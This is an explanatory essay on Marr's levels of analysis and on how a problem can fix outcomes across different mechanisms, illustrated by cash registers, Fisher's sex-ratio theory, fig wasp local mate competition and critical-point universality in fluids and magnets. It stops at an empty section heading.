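# Marr's levels of analysis and outcomes fixed by the problem being solved

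## Marr's three levels of explanation

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of explanation for a system that processes information, such as a brain, a calculator or a computer program. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separated three questions: what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem, what procedure it uses to solve it, and what physical material the procedure runs in. Cognitive scientists have applied the scheme to minds for over forty years and now apply it to AI as well.

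Marr's scheme is also relevant beyond vision, to the question of when the problem alone determines how a system turns out, so that systems with very different internals end up alike. Arguments about the risks of AI often depend on this question. One person compares AI with humans, evolved animals or an ideal decision-maker, and another objects that AI works differently. Whether that objection succeeds depends on which of Marr's levels the comparison relied on.

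### The cash register

Marr (1982), in the book *Vision*, introduced the levels with a supermarket cash register. The register adds up prices. Why does it add them, and not multiply them? Marr's answer is that shoppers already have firm ideas about fair payment, which he wrote down as four rules:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying just the something.
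2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference to the total.
4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent nothing.

Multiplication breaks the first rule, since zero times five dollars is zero. Marr says it is a theorem that the four rules define addition. That is right if one takes the rule about piles at face value, but associativity, his algebraic name for it, is a weaker condition. It requires only that a∗(b∗c) equal (a∗b)∗c, and many operations satisfy it along with the other three properties. One is a∗b = ∛(a³ + b³). A register using it would charge about 4.50 dollars for a 3-dollar item and a 4-dollar item together. The argument for addition therefore also needs the fact that, outside the machine, money adds up in the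 ordinary way. A customer who pays for the two items separately spends 3 dollars and then 4, or 7 dollars in total, so the single bill must also come to 7 dollars.

All of that belongs to the computational level, which covers what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem in its environment. It leaves open much of how the system works, including the representations and the procedure, which belong to the algorithmic level. A register can hold the number thirty-seven as 37, as 100101 in binary or, in principle, as XXXVII, and the choice affects which tasks are easy. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. With Arabic numerals, a register can use the addition method taught in schools, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a column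 passes nine.

The implementational level concerns how the procedure runs physically. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the transistors in a shop's cash register, though the physical mechanisms differ. Marr's favourite illustration is a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable method.

The levels are "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware influences procedure. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring takes few resources and grows in three dimensions, whereas the conventional computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as gates. Brains therefore suit parallel procedures, while those computers suited step-by-step ones. The sum of 3 and 4 is the same whatever the hardware or procedure.

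The scheme is a few years older than the book. Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio traced it to their conversations in the spring of 1976. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalled that they began from an argument about the fly's visual system, in which he and Werner Reichardt had separated circuits, algorithms and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. A memo of that year by Marr and Poggio (1976), *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with mechanisms and hardware as separate levels. It already contained the idea most important to this report, that the problem determines the nature of the computation, while the available hardware shapes the mechanisms.

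### Why the function suits the environment

Many readers of Marr take the computational level to cover only what a system computes, and leave out why. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, identifies the level with behaviour, meaning the mapping from a system's inputs to its outputs. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that this kind of reading omits half of what Marr meant.

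To hold the eyes on a target, the brain has to turn signals about how fast the eyes are moving into signals about where they should be. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network in the brainstem does this for horizontal movements by integrating velocity over time. It computes an integral because an eye's new position is its old position plus the integral of its velocity. A network that multiplied or factorized instead would send the eyes to the wrong place.

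The difference matters when comparing systems. A complete table of one system's inputs and outputs describes only that system. If we also know why the function is the right one, we have a reason to expect it in any system that must work out position from velocity, whatever its parts. Some philosophers doubt that such an account explains much without the mechanism, but it can support this expectation whether or not they are right.

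*Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, by Shagrir and Bechtel, discusses the problem of matching what the left eye sees with what the right eye sees. If each eye receives four dots, there are sixteen possible pairs, and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system finds the correct pairs by applying two conditions: each dot has at most one partner, and the shift between the two images changes smoothly almost everywhere. These conditions work because a point on a surface is in one place at a time and most objects have smooth surfaces. In a world of spiky objects, the shift would change abruptly in many places, and the same computation would no longer find the right pairs, even though nothing inside the head had changed.

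Researchers still use the "why" requirement to reject proposed theories. *Surprisal* measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it, and psycholinguists often take that probability from a language model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues that the resulting values are not a theory at Marr's computational level. Such a theory would have to specify the computation's goal and explain why it is appropriate, which is hard while nobody understands what the model's internal transformations encode.

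### Problems that may have no clean theory

Marr thought that some problems have no neat computational theory. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided solutions into two types. A Type 1 theory specifies what to compute and why, and finding a procedure is a separate job. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The mathematics is the same whether a computer runs the step-by-step Fast Fourier Transform or an optical device computes the transform in parallel with light.

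A Type 2 theory describes many processes that act at once and whose interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr suggested protein folding as an example. At any moment, only a few of the possible forces on the chain of amino acids determine how it folds, but most of the forces matter at some point. A simplified theory has to ignore some of them, so it gets part of the process wrong. The most promising work in 1977 modelled the amino acids, their geometry, the surrounding fluid and random thermal motion in detail, and ran the simulation until it settled. Marr suspected that English grammar might be similar, a set of useful conventions for expressing thoughts as a sequence of words, with no deep underlying principle.

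Differences in mechanism can matter a great deal for an outcome of this second kind, because removing or replacing one of the interacting processes may change the result in ways that nobody could predict from the problem alone. But one often cannot tell which kind an outcome is. Marr called the distinction a spectrum, and pointed out that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not prove that none exists.

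It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and accept a neat theory that predicts well over the range people have tested but is the wrong sort of explanation. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics of their light intensities. The rule was clean and fitted much of the data, but Marr thought the real explanation was a collection of rather messy processes for grouping parts of an image, and that the rule merely approximated their combined effect.

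Naming a goal does not supply a Type 1 theory either. Marr observed that "take the opponent's king" states the aim of chess but hardly describes the computational problem of achieving it. His remark is also relevant to AI, where a training objective may be just as short.

### Same outcome, different mechanism

Multiple realizability is the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same higher-level property or function. The idea applies to chemical, biological and social kinds as much as to minds (*Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but philosophers of mind made it famous. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs could all feel pain or hunger although their brains differ too much to share a single kind of brain state. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus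 in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees.

The same relation holds between neighbouring levels of Marr's scheme. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. A chooser can calculate the averages, sample a few possible outcomes, or pick whatever pays best in the likeliest case. These procedures often agree, but not always. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, option A pays 10 dollars on heads and nothing on tails, and option B pays 8 dollars either way. A is worth 6 dollars on average and B is worth 8, yet picking whatever pays best in the likeliest case leads to A. Cooper and Peebles (2017), in *On the relation between Marr's levels*, argue that requiring a lower level to implement the higher-level function exactly is unnecessarily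 restrictive. That seems sensible, but it means that "the same function" is often only roughly the same, and one has to check how close the match is.

Experimenters once rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Polger recounts that sceptics about multiple realizability reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. So perhaps the outcome was not really the same and the mechanism was not really different.

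A *mechanistic disanalogy* is a difference in mechanism between two systems being compared. It usually comes up as an objection when people expect system B to show the same outcome as system A. A critic points out that B lacks the mechanism that produces the outcome in A, which raises the question of whether there is still reason to expect that outcome in B.

A difference in mechanism undermines a prediction carried over from one system to another if the first system's mechanism was the only reason for the prediction. An old mechanical cash register rings when the drawer opens because a small hammer strikes a bell, so nobody should expect that sound from an electronic register with no bell. But both registers should give a total of 7 dollars for a 3-dollar and a 4-dollar item, because both are used in shops that follow the rules of payment. The new register has a chip instead of gears, but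 this doesn't undermine the prediction about the total, which never depended on the gears.

Marr used this reasoning against a common objection of his day, that brains cannot be much like computers because brains work in parallel and computers work serially. He replied that this is a difference in procedure. A programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one, so the difference is no reason to think that a computer could not perform the same tasks, though it may well be a reason to think that the computer would be slower. Marr also compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics, and airliners fly without them. *The New Associationism* (2026) similarly argues that comparisons between deep learning and human minds are "not hostage to implementational details" if they concern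 the general structure of learning.

I would not be safe, however, to conclude that B will show the outcome merely because this objection to it has failed.

That requires a positive argument, and the same four questions help test any such argument. How precisely does the claim specify the outcome? What does it assume about the problem? What pushes the system to solve the problem well? Do all good solutions share the outcome?

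### The four questions at the checkout

It helps to write down the outcome precisely before asking what explains it, because an argument can shift from one description of the outcome to another without anybody noticing. The rules of payment can settle the claim "The register shows 7 dollars" to the cent. "The register does arithmetic" is too loose, since a machine that multiplied the prices would also satisfy it. "The register carries a digit when a column passes nine" is too specific, since a binary machine never does that and still gets every bill right.

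The assumptions about the problem are so familiar that they are easy to overlook. Suppose the shop sells tins at a dollar each and offers three for the price of two. Three tins in one pile now cost 2 dollars, but a pile of two and a pile of one cost 3 dollars in total. Addition was the right function for a shop without such offers, but now the rule about piles fails and a register that only adds will overcharge.

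The rules of fair payment can't make a cash register follow them, and a register with a worn part can break them all day. Registers mostly get totals right because manufacturers test them, shopkeepers lose money when the total is too low, and customers complain when it is too high. These pressures only correct errors that somebody checks for. A register that goes wrong on totals above 10,000 dollars could sit in a corner shop for years without anyone finding out. For AI systems, much of the pressure is on record in the training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that people define this objective explicitly even when they understand little else about the resulting system.

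Finally, a system can solve its problem very well and still lack the outcome, if the problem can also be solved without it. Each bill has only one correct total, so all registers that are always right give the same totals, but they may calculate them differently. One may carry digits, another may count up a cent at a time, and a third may look up sums in a stored table. Someone who knew only that a register was always right could predict the next total without opening the case, but would have to open it to find out whether the register uses binary or decimal.

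## Why sex ratios settle near one to one

In many animal species, males and females are about equally common, even though the species differ in how they mate and in how an embryo becomes male or female. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, gave the standard explanation in a 1930 book. The pressure towards equal numbers has to come from breeding itself, because nobody checks a population's sex ratio and corrects it.

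### Fisher's argument

Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. If m males and f females produce N offspring, the average male has N/m and the average female has N/f, so the rarer sex has the higher average.

Suppose a generation consists of 20 males and 80 females, who produce 240 offspring. Males average 12 offspring each and females 3. A mother in the previous generation whose ten children match this mix has two sons and eight daughters, and can expect 2 × 12 + 8 × 3 = 48 grandchildren. With five sons and five daughters she could expect 75, and with ten sons 120. If a tendency to have sons is heritable, it will become more common, and so will males.

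The advantage shrinks as this happens. With 40 males and 60 females, a son gives his mother an average of 6 grandchildren and a daughter gives her 4. With 50 of each, both average 4.8, and a mother's mix of sons and daughters no longer affects how many grandchildren she has. If males become more common than females, daughters bring more grandchildren than sons, so the population returns to an even ratio from either side.

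As Osborne (1996) points out in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, the first edition of Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871) contains the core of this argument, which Darwin cut from the second edition for reasons that remain unclear. In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Darwin's version was narrower than Fisher's because it assumed monogamy, in which surplus males cannot find a partner and so are useless. In 1884 Carl Düsing removed that assumption by working with averages. If 5 of 20 males father all 240 offspring, they have 48 each and the other 15 have none, but a son still brings 12 grandchildren on average. The equilibrium is therefore the same for a species with harems as for a monogamous one.

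In Fisher's argument, the problem is how parents can compete with other parents for a share of the next generation, not how a species can grow quickly. A few males can often fertilise many females, so a species would grow fastest with mostly daughters, but competition between parents produces far more males than the species requires.

### Equal investment, which need not mean equal numbers

The example assumed that sons and daughters take the same amount of food and effort to raise. Suppose instead that a son takes c₁ units and a daughter c₂, and that each parent has a fixed number of units to give. A unit given to sons then yields N/(m·c₁) grandchildren, and a unit given to daughters yields N/(f·c₂). Parents gain by shifting units to whichever sex yields more grandchildren per unit, until the yields are equal at m·c₁ = f·c₂. The population then devotes as much food and effort in total to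 sons as to daughters, which is Fisher's actual result.

The stable share of sons is therefore c₂/(c₁ + c₂). If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, the share is one third. It is one half only when sons and daughters take equal resources. Deaths also affect the ratio, but only those that occur while parents are still providing care. If more boys than girls die during those years, the average newborn boy uses less of his parents' resources, which favours an excess of boys at birth. Humans do have such an excess. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published London christening records with more boys than girls in each of 82 years, and the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli replied that a chance of 18/35 for a boy, about 51 percent, would fit them.

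### Does the explanation identify a cause?

An ordinary causal explanation of today's sex ratio would describe some earlier ratio and trace how it changed. Fisher's argument doesn't need the earlier ratio, because a population that was 10 percent or 90 percent male a thousand years ago would still have settled near one to one. The exceptions are populations with only one sex, which cannot breed. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, introduced that term for explanations that show a system would reach the same end state from many starting points and by many routes. Sober concluded that such explanations are not causal, since they leave open which route the population took.

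Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, replies that Sober conflates two kinds of reason. When a rock dropped from one metre lands at 4.4 metres per second, the height of the drop is the reason for its speed. The law relating height to speed is the reason why the height matters, but Skow denies that it is another reason for the speed. In the same way, the cause of today's even ratio is that the population never became all male or all female, and Fisher's reasoning explains why that was enough. This keeps a cause in the explanation, but a very uninformative one. A population that stayed at 20 males to 80 females for some other reason would also never have been all male or all female, so nearly all the information is in Fisher's reasoning, which Skow moves to the second level, as a reason why the cause matters.

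Others hold that the explanation is causal but leaves out detail. The philosopher Michael Strevens compares the case to a ball released at the rim of a basin. On his view, an explanation of why the ball ends up at the bottom describes its actual path, but so abstractly that the description fits every other path too. Pendergraft adds in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* that even if the starting ratio can be left out, the forces of selection cannot, because without them the explanation is only a claim that the population somehow reaches one to one.

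Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, doubts that models like Fisher's describe those forces accurately, even roughly. They typically assume an infinite population, which removes random changes in gene frequencies, and they often assume that parents reproduce asexually, even though the theory is about sons and daughters. For Rice, the explanation comes from the trade-off between producing sons and producing daughters. A model that included one species' history would be less helpful for explaining why the same ratio recurs in species with very different histories. Rice and Robert Batterman later made a related case for highly simplified models of fluids.

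All of these philosophers accept that the starting ratio hardly matters, so the dispute over the word "causal" does not affect the prediction. Pendergraft's point does affect it, because the starting ratio is irrelevant only where selection favors the rarer sex. Without such selection, there is no reason to expect an even ratio.

### When brothers compete for the same mates

Fisher's averages assume that males and females mate at random across a large population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what happens when they don't. He considered parasitic wasps whose young mate where they hatch before the daughters fly off to lay eggs elsewhere. If a single mother laid all the eggs, her sons compete only with one another to mate with their sisters. Once she has enough sons to fertilise all her daughters, another son adds no grandchildren and takes the place of a daughter.

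With two mothers, some competition between families returns. Suppose each lays 100 eggs and the other mother produces 25 sons and 75 daughters. One can score a mother by adding her own daughters to the number of females her sons mate with:

- With 25 sons, she has 75 daughters, and her sons win half of the 150 available females, for a score of 150.
- With 50 sons, she has only 50 daughters. Her sons win two thirds of 125 females, and the score falls to about 133.
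- With 10 sons, she has 90 daughters, but her sons win only about 47 of 165 females, for a score of about 137.

Neither change brings a gain, because 25 percent sons is the stable share for two mothers. For n mothers with equal clutches, let x be the fraction of sons in one mother's clutch and r the fraction in each of the others. Her score per egg is 1 − 2x + nx/(x + (n − 1)r). The ratio is stable when a small change in x from r brings no gain, and setting the derivative to zero at x = r gives r = (n − 1)/(2n). That is 25 percent for two mothers and 40 percent for five, and it approaches 50 percent as the number grows. Fisher's even ratio is the special case in which very many families compete.

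Biologists call this situation local mate competition. It changes the sex ratio that natural selection favors by changing who competes with whom, even if the wasps' bodies and genes stay the same.

### What fig wasps do

Pollinating fig wasps suit this theory unusually well. One or a few mothers enter a fig and lay their eggs in the flowers inside. Their offspring mate there before the daughters leave. In many species the mothers die in the fig, so researchers can later count how many there were.

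Hamilton's share needs a correction for wasp genetics. Unfertilised eggs become sons and fertilised eggs become daughters, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which makes daughters somewhat more valuable to her. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) gives the correction as a factor of (4n − 2)/(4n − 1) if every fig has n mothers.

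| Mothers per fig | Share of sons, basic formula | Share of sons, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

So the machinery of inheritance does affect the predicted ratio, but much less than the number of competing mothers does.

The share of sons generally rises with the number of mothers, as the theory predicts. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical figures of about 10 percent sons for one mother, 25 percent for two and 40 percent for four. Greeff and Kjellberg compared 36 data sets from 25 species with the theory and found that the share rose in almost all of them. The exact percentages fit less well. Broods from two mothers averaged 1.5 percentage points fewer sons than predicted, and broods from three averaged 4.3 points fewer. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection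 theory and sex ratios. II. On applying the theory*, had already found that observed ratios were consistently below those predicted by the earlier models. For lone mothers the formula gives zero sons, but in practice they need sons to fertilise the daughters and chew a way out of the fig. Across 39 species, lone mothers averaged 12 percent sons.

Selection is strong far from the best sex ratio and weak near it, which may explain why the wasps get close to that ratio without matching it exactly. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that a lone mother who lays 10 percent sons gains 80 percent in fitness over one who lays half sons, if the rest of the population lays half sons. But when two mothers lay 210 eggs each, the best number of sons is 45, and any number from 42 to 48 lowers fitness by about a tenth of a percent or less. The best ratio also keeps changing because clutch sizes and rivals' behaviour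 vary.

A fig wasp seems to adjust the sex ratio of her offspring to rivals largely through the order in which she lays. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2015) reports that when mothers of five species were killed after an hour of laying, 66 to 70 percent of their offspring were male, compared with 14 to 21 percent for mothers who laid for their whole lives. Mothers lay most of their sons first. When several share a fig, they run short of flowers before they have laid all their daughters, so the share of sons rises without the mothers counting their rivals. In some species, mothers also lay extra sons when other mothers are present.

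Such a simple procedure can go wrong. In *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025) report putting single *Ceratosolen arabicus* mothers into figs either alone or after a female of another species. The other female's offspring would not compete with the mother's sons for mates, so her best ratio was still that of a lone mother. But the share of sons rose from 10 percent among lone mothers to 16 percent after one species and 25 percent after another. The wrong ratio reduced these mothers' fitness by 5 and 12 percent respectively, on top of what they lost through having less room for eggs. The experiment had only 20 usable clutches, but the effect of the second species was large. In the wild, *C. arabicus* shares about 15 percent of its figs with that species and has done so for at least 750 generations, so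 rarity does not obviously explain the error. The researchers attribute it to a crude mechanism that evolution cannot easily refine for each situation separately.

### Limits set by the machinery

Local mate competition moves the equilibrium, whereas the machinery that produces sons and daughters can leave the equilibrium where it was but prevent the population from reaching it. Suppose that every parent in the earlier population of 20 males and 80 females has two sons in ten offspring, whatever its genes. A son still brings 12 grandchildren and a daughter 3, but no parent has a heritable tendency to produce more sons, so the ratio stays at 20 to 80 indefinitely. This mechanistic disanalogy would defeat the prediction of a one-to-one ratio, even though Fisher's account of the rewards remained correct.

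Fisher built his model without evidence of genes for sex ratio. Sober, in *Philosophy of Biology*, does not think this disqualifies it, since biologists take many models seriously before anyone finds the genes. Looking for heritable variation today would not settle whether sex ratio was heritable when selection was changing it, because selection may have used up the variation. Even for fig wasps, Greeff and Kjellberg found no study of whether differences in sex ratio are heritable.

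In mammals, the main constraint on the sex ratio is chromosomal. About half of a father's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, so sperm production yields roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters whether or not selection currently favours an even ratio. An even ratio in mammals is therefore weak evidence for Fisher's argument. The wasps provide better evidence, because a mother can control the sex of each egg by fertilising it or not, and her ratio shifts in the predicted direction when the number of competing mothers changes. This form of sex determination has evolved several times in species with local mate competition, which suggests that selection can sometimes replace a mechanism that constrains the sex ratio.

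Genes that distort their own transmission are harder to classify, because the mechanism of inheritance changes which sex ratio selection favours. Fisher's argument counts grandchildren through sons and daughters alike, which is right for a gene that passes equally through both. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so if it disables sperm carrying an X, it can spread even when males are already too common. Unchecked, it could leave a population with almost no females. *Wolbachia* bacteria create the opposite bias. They pass to offspring through eggs but not sperm, so sons can't transmit them, and in many insects they skew broods towards daughters. They are also common in fig wasps, but pollinating species with and without *Wolbachia* have similar average sex ratios. Greeff and Kjellberg suggest this is because, if a brood has too few males to open the fig, the daughters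 die inside along with any bacteria they carry.

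## Why fluids and magnets behave alike at critical points

Natural selection pushes different species towards similar sex ratios. Many fluids and magnets also behave alike at their critical points, though nothing selects or rewards that behaviour. They match each other far more closely than fig wasps' sex ratios match Hamilton's formula.

In a sealed container below 31°C, carbon dioxide can separate into a dense liquid and a thinner vapour. As the container warms, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser. If the container holds the right amount of carbon dioxide, the two become indistinguishable at about 31°C. The temperature and pressure at which this happens are the *critical point* of carbon dioxide. The Irish chemist Thomas Andrews discovered it in the nineteenth century. About thirty years later, Pierre Curie noticed a similarity with iron, whose magnetization shrinks as it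 warms and vanishes at about 770°C.

### The exponents they share

Let t be the fraction by which the absolute temperature is below its critical value. Close to the critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour is proportional to t^β. The power β is a *critical exponent*. For a magnet, β describes the magnetization in the same way. If β is 1/2, making t ten times smaller cuts the density difference to 32 percent of what it was. If β is 0.326, the same change cuts it only to 47 percent. The heat capacity rises near the critical point in proportion to t^−α, where α is another critical exponent.

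The physicist Lev Landau proposed the first general theory of such transitions. It is a *mean-field* theory, which treats each part of a material as responding to the average state of the whole. For a small magnetization m, the free energy is roughly −atm² + bm⁴, where a and b are positive constants that depend on the material. It is lowest when m² = at/2b, so m is proportional to the square root of t and β is 1/2. The constants affect the size of the magnetization but not the exponent. Landau's theory therefore implied that fluids and magnets share an exponent, but its value of 1/2 was wrong.

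*Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* (Blöte, Luijten and Heringa, 1995) collects measurements from dozens of experiments. The table gives some of the more precise ones for fluids and two for magnets. For the liquid mixtures, β describes the difference in composition between two layers that merge at the critical point.

| System | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.324 ± 0.002 | 0.111 ± 0.001 |
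| Ethane | 0.327 ± 0.002 | |
| Hydrogen | 0.326 ± 0.003 | |
| Isobutyric acid and water | 0.326 ± 0.003 | |
| Triethylamine, water and heavy water | | 0.110 ± 0.004 |
| Dysprosium aluminium garnet (magnet) | 0.33 ± 0.01 | |
| Cobalt fluoride (magnet) | | 0.109 ± 0.006 |
| Theory, three-dimensional Ising class | 0.3264 | 0.1101 |
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 | 0 |

Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) calculated the exponents ν = 0.629971 and η = 0.036298 in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*. The theoretical values in the second-to-last row follow from these through the standard relations β = ν(1 + η)/2 and α = 2 − 3ν. The researchers' calculation uses consistency conditions on a theory that looks the same at every scale, and no facts about any particular material.

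Some experiments agree less well. Blöte and colleagues also list values of 0.355 for caesium and 0.289 for one liquid mixture, and a study of sulphur hexafluoride that found mean-field exponents where other studies of it did not. They generally could not identify the cause, but some analyses had ignored corrections that matter when a measurement is not close enough to the critical point. No measurement of β in the table is close to 0.5, so the evidence counts against the mean-field value even with the outliers included.

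A *universality class* is a set of physically different systems that share the same large-scale behaviour near a critical point. The class shared by fluids and some magnets is named after the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and have lower energy when they point the same way as their neighbours. It was designed as a simple model of a magnet, but it also describes a crude fluid if "up" means that a cell of the grid contains a molecule and "down" means that it is empty. Real molecules do not sit in cells, yet the model gives the right exponent for carbon dioxide to two or three digits.

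### Renormalization with random numbers

*Renormalization* explains why fluids and magnets behave alike at critical points. This calculation repeatedly merges neighbouring parts of a system into larger units, which is called coarse-graining, and then rescales the result to allow comparison with the previous stage. Sums of random numbers provide an example that needs only arithmetic.

Suppose we draw independent random numbers from any distribution with a mean of zero and a finite variance, add them in pairs, divide each sum by √2, and then repeat the procedure with the new numbers. Each round leaves the variance unchanged, because adding two independent numbers doubles it and dividing by √2 halves it.

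The shape of the distribution does change. *Skewness* measures how lopsided it is, and depends on the average cube of the numbers. Addition doubles that average and division by √2 makes it 2√2 times smaller, so skewness shrinks by a factor of √2 each round. *Excess kurtosis* compares the tails with those of the normal distribution, the bell curve. The quantity it is calculated from also doubles on addition, but division by √2 makes it four times smaller, so excess kurtosis halves each round.

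An exponential distribution, which describes random waiting times, and a fair coin flip scored as +1 or −1 are very different starting points. The exponential is shifted to have a mean of zero, and the coin's skewness is zero throughout.

| Rounds | Numbers in each sum | Skewness, waiting times | Excess kurtosis, waiting times | Excess kurtosis, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
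| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.002 |

Both distributions approach the normal distribution, which is a *fixed point* of the procedure because adding two independent normal numbers and dividing by √2 gives a number with the same normal distribution. This convergence is the central limit theorem, and the starting shape stops mattering because of the shrinking factors.

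Even a small nonzero mean grows instead of fading, because each round multiplies it by √2. A mean of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after ten rounds and about 10 after twenty. Physicists call a property *relevant* if it grows in this way and *irrelevant* if it shrinks, so here the mean is relevant while skewness and kurtosis are irrelevant. The result also requires finite variance. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that adding two numbers drawn from it doubles the width. Dividing by √2 only partly offsets this, so the distribution gets wider every round and never approaches a bell curve.

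### From random numbers to spins

For a magnet, one can group the spins into blocks and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of its members do, breaking ties at random. Shrinking the picture restores the original spacing between spins. One then works out what interactions between the new spins would produce the same large-scale behaviour, so each round turns one set of interactions into another.

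The *correlation length* is roughly the distance over which fluctuations are related. Replacing each block two spins wide with a single spin halves this length, measured in the new spacing. Away from the critical point the length is finite, so repeated halving soon makes it short and the system moves away from critical behaviour. At the critical point it is infinite, and halving leaves it infinite. Critical systems therefore remain critical, and those in the same universality class approach the same fixed point.

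As with the random numbers, each small departure from the fixed point grows or shrinks by its own factor. Simulations by Blöte and colleagues give these factors for the three-dimensional Ising model. Each time the width of the blocks doubles, the distance from the critical temperature grows by a factor of 2^1.587, or about 3, and the effect of an external magnetic field grows by a factor of 2^2.48, or about 5.6. These are the only two relevant properties. The irrelevant property that shrinks most slowly does so by a factor of 2^0.82, or about 1.8, so only 0.3 percent of it remains after ten doublings.

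The exponent β follows from the two relevant factors. Each round multiplies t by 2^1.587. It also multiplies the magnetization, in the rescaled units, by 2^0.5185, where 0.5185 is the number of dimensions, 3, minus the magnetic field's exponent, 2.4815. If the magnetization is proportional to t^β, then 2^0.5185 must equal (2^1.587)^β, which gives β = 0.5185/1.587 = 0.327. This calculation uses only properties that a magnet shares with the rest of its class.

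The same calculation shows how close to the critical temperature an experiment has to be. Corrections from the most persistent irrelevant property shrink roughly as t^0.52, so going a hundred times closer makes them only about eleven times smaller. An experimenter who ignores them can easily get an exponent slightly wrong.

Unlike the independent random numbers, spins at a critical point are correlated over all distances. Their fixed point in three dimensions is not the normal distribution, and physicists find the growth factors with simulations, long series expansions or numerical calculations like the one Chang and colleagues made, rather than from a one-line formula. In more than four dimensions, however, the mean-field exponents are correct. As *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) explains, each site then has so many others nearby that their effects average out.

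### Which details matter

Three properties do most of the work in deciding which class a system belongs to.

- **Spatial dimension.** For the Ising model, β is 1/8 in two dimensions, 0.326 in three and 1/2 above four. Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, even calculated exponents for fractional dimensions between three and four.
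- **Symmetry.** In an Ising magnet, the magnetization can point only one way or the opposite way along a line. If it can turn freely in three dimensions, β is about 0.37. In two dimensions such a magnet has no transition above absolute zero at all.
- **Range of interaction.** The Ising values require forces that fade quickly with distance. If every spin interacts equally with every other, mean-field theory is exact.

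Critical behavior depends on the effective range of the forces, which can be hard to judge from the microscopic forces. Electrical forces between ions reach a long way, so many physicists expected some ionic fluids to have mean-field exponents, and early experiments seemed to support this. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, report a later consensus that all ionic fluids belong to the Ising class, though some show Ising behavior only extremely close to the critical point. A likely reason is that ions of opposite charge gather around one another and screen the force.

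Many other microscopic details do not affect the critical exponents. Small disagreements between published exponents had raised the possibility that universality failed in three dimensions, so Blöte and colleagues tested it by simulating three models with different microscopic rules. In the first, spins interact only with their nearest neighbours. In the second, they also interact with more distant ones, and in the third, a spin can be zero as well as up or down. The nearest-neighbour coupling at the critical point varied threefold across the models (0.222, 0.128 and 0.393), but the growth exponent for temperature was nearly the same (1.589, 1.587 and 1.588, with errors of up to 0.002).

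Fluids also differ from magnets in their symmetry. Reversing every spin in an Ising magnet with no outside field leaves the energy unchanged, but a real fluid has no equally exact symmetry between liquid and vapour. Pelissetto and Vicari cite calculations in which the leading effect of this asymmetry shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 or more with each doubling of scale, so the fluid acquires the symmetry as it approaches the fixed point. This derived result is stronger than the observation that fluids and magnets have similar exponents.

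The derivation shows that if a system has short-range forces and the right symmetry, it will have β = 0.326 in three dimensions. But physicists have to use experiments and what they know about carbon dioxide's molecules to establish separately that it has those properties.

### Does irrelevance explain the likeness?

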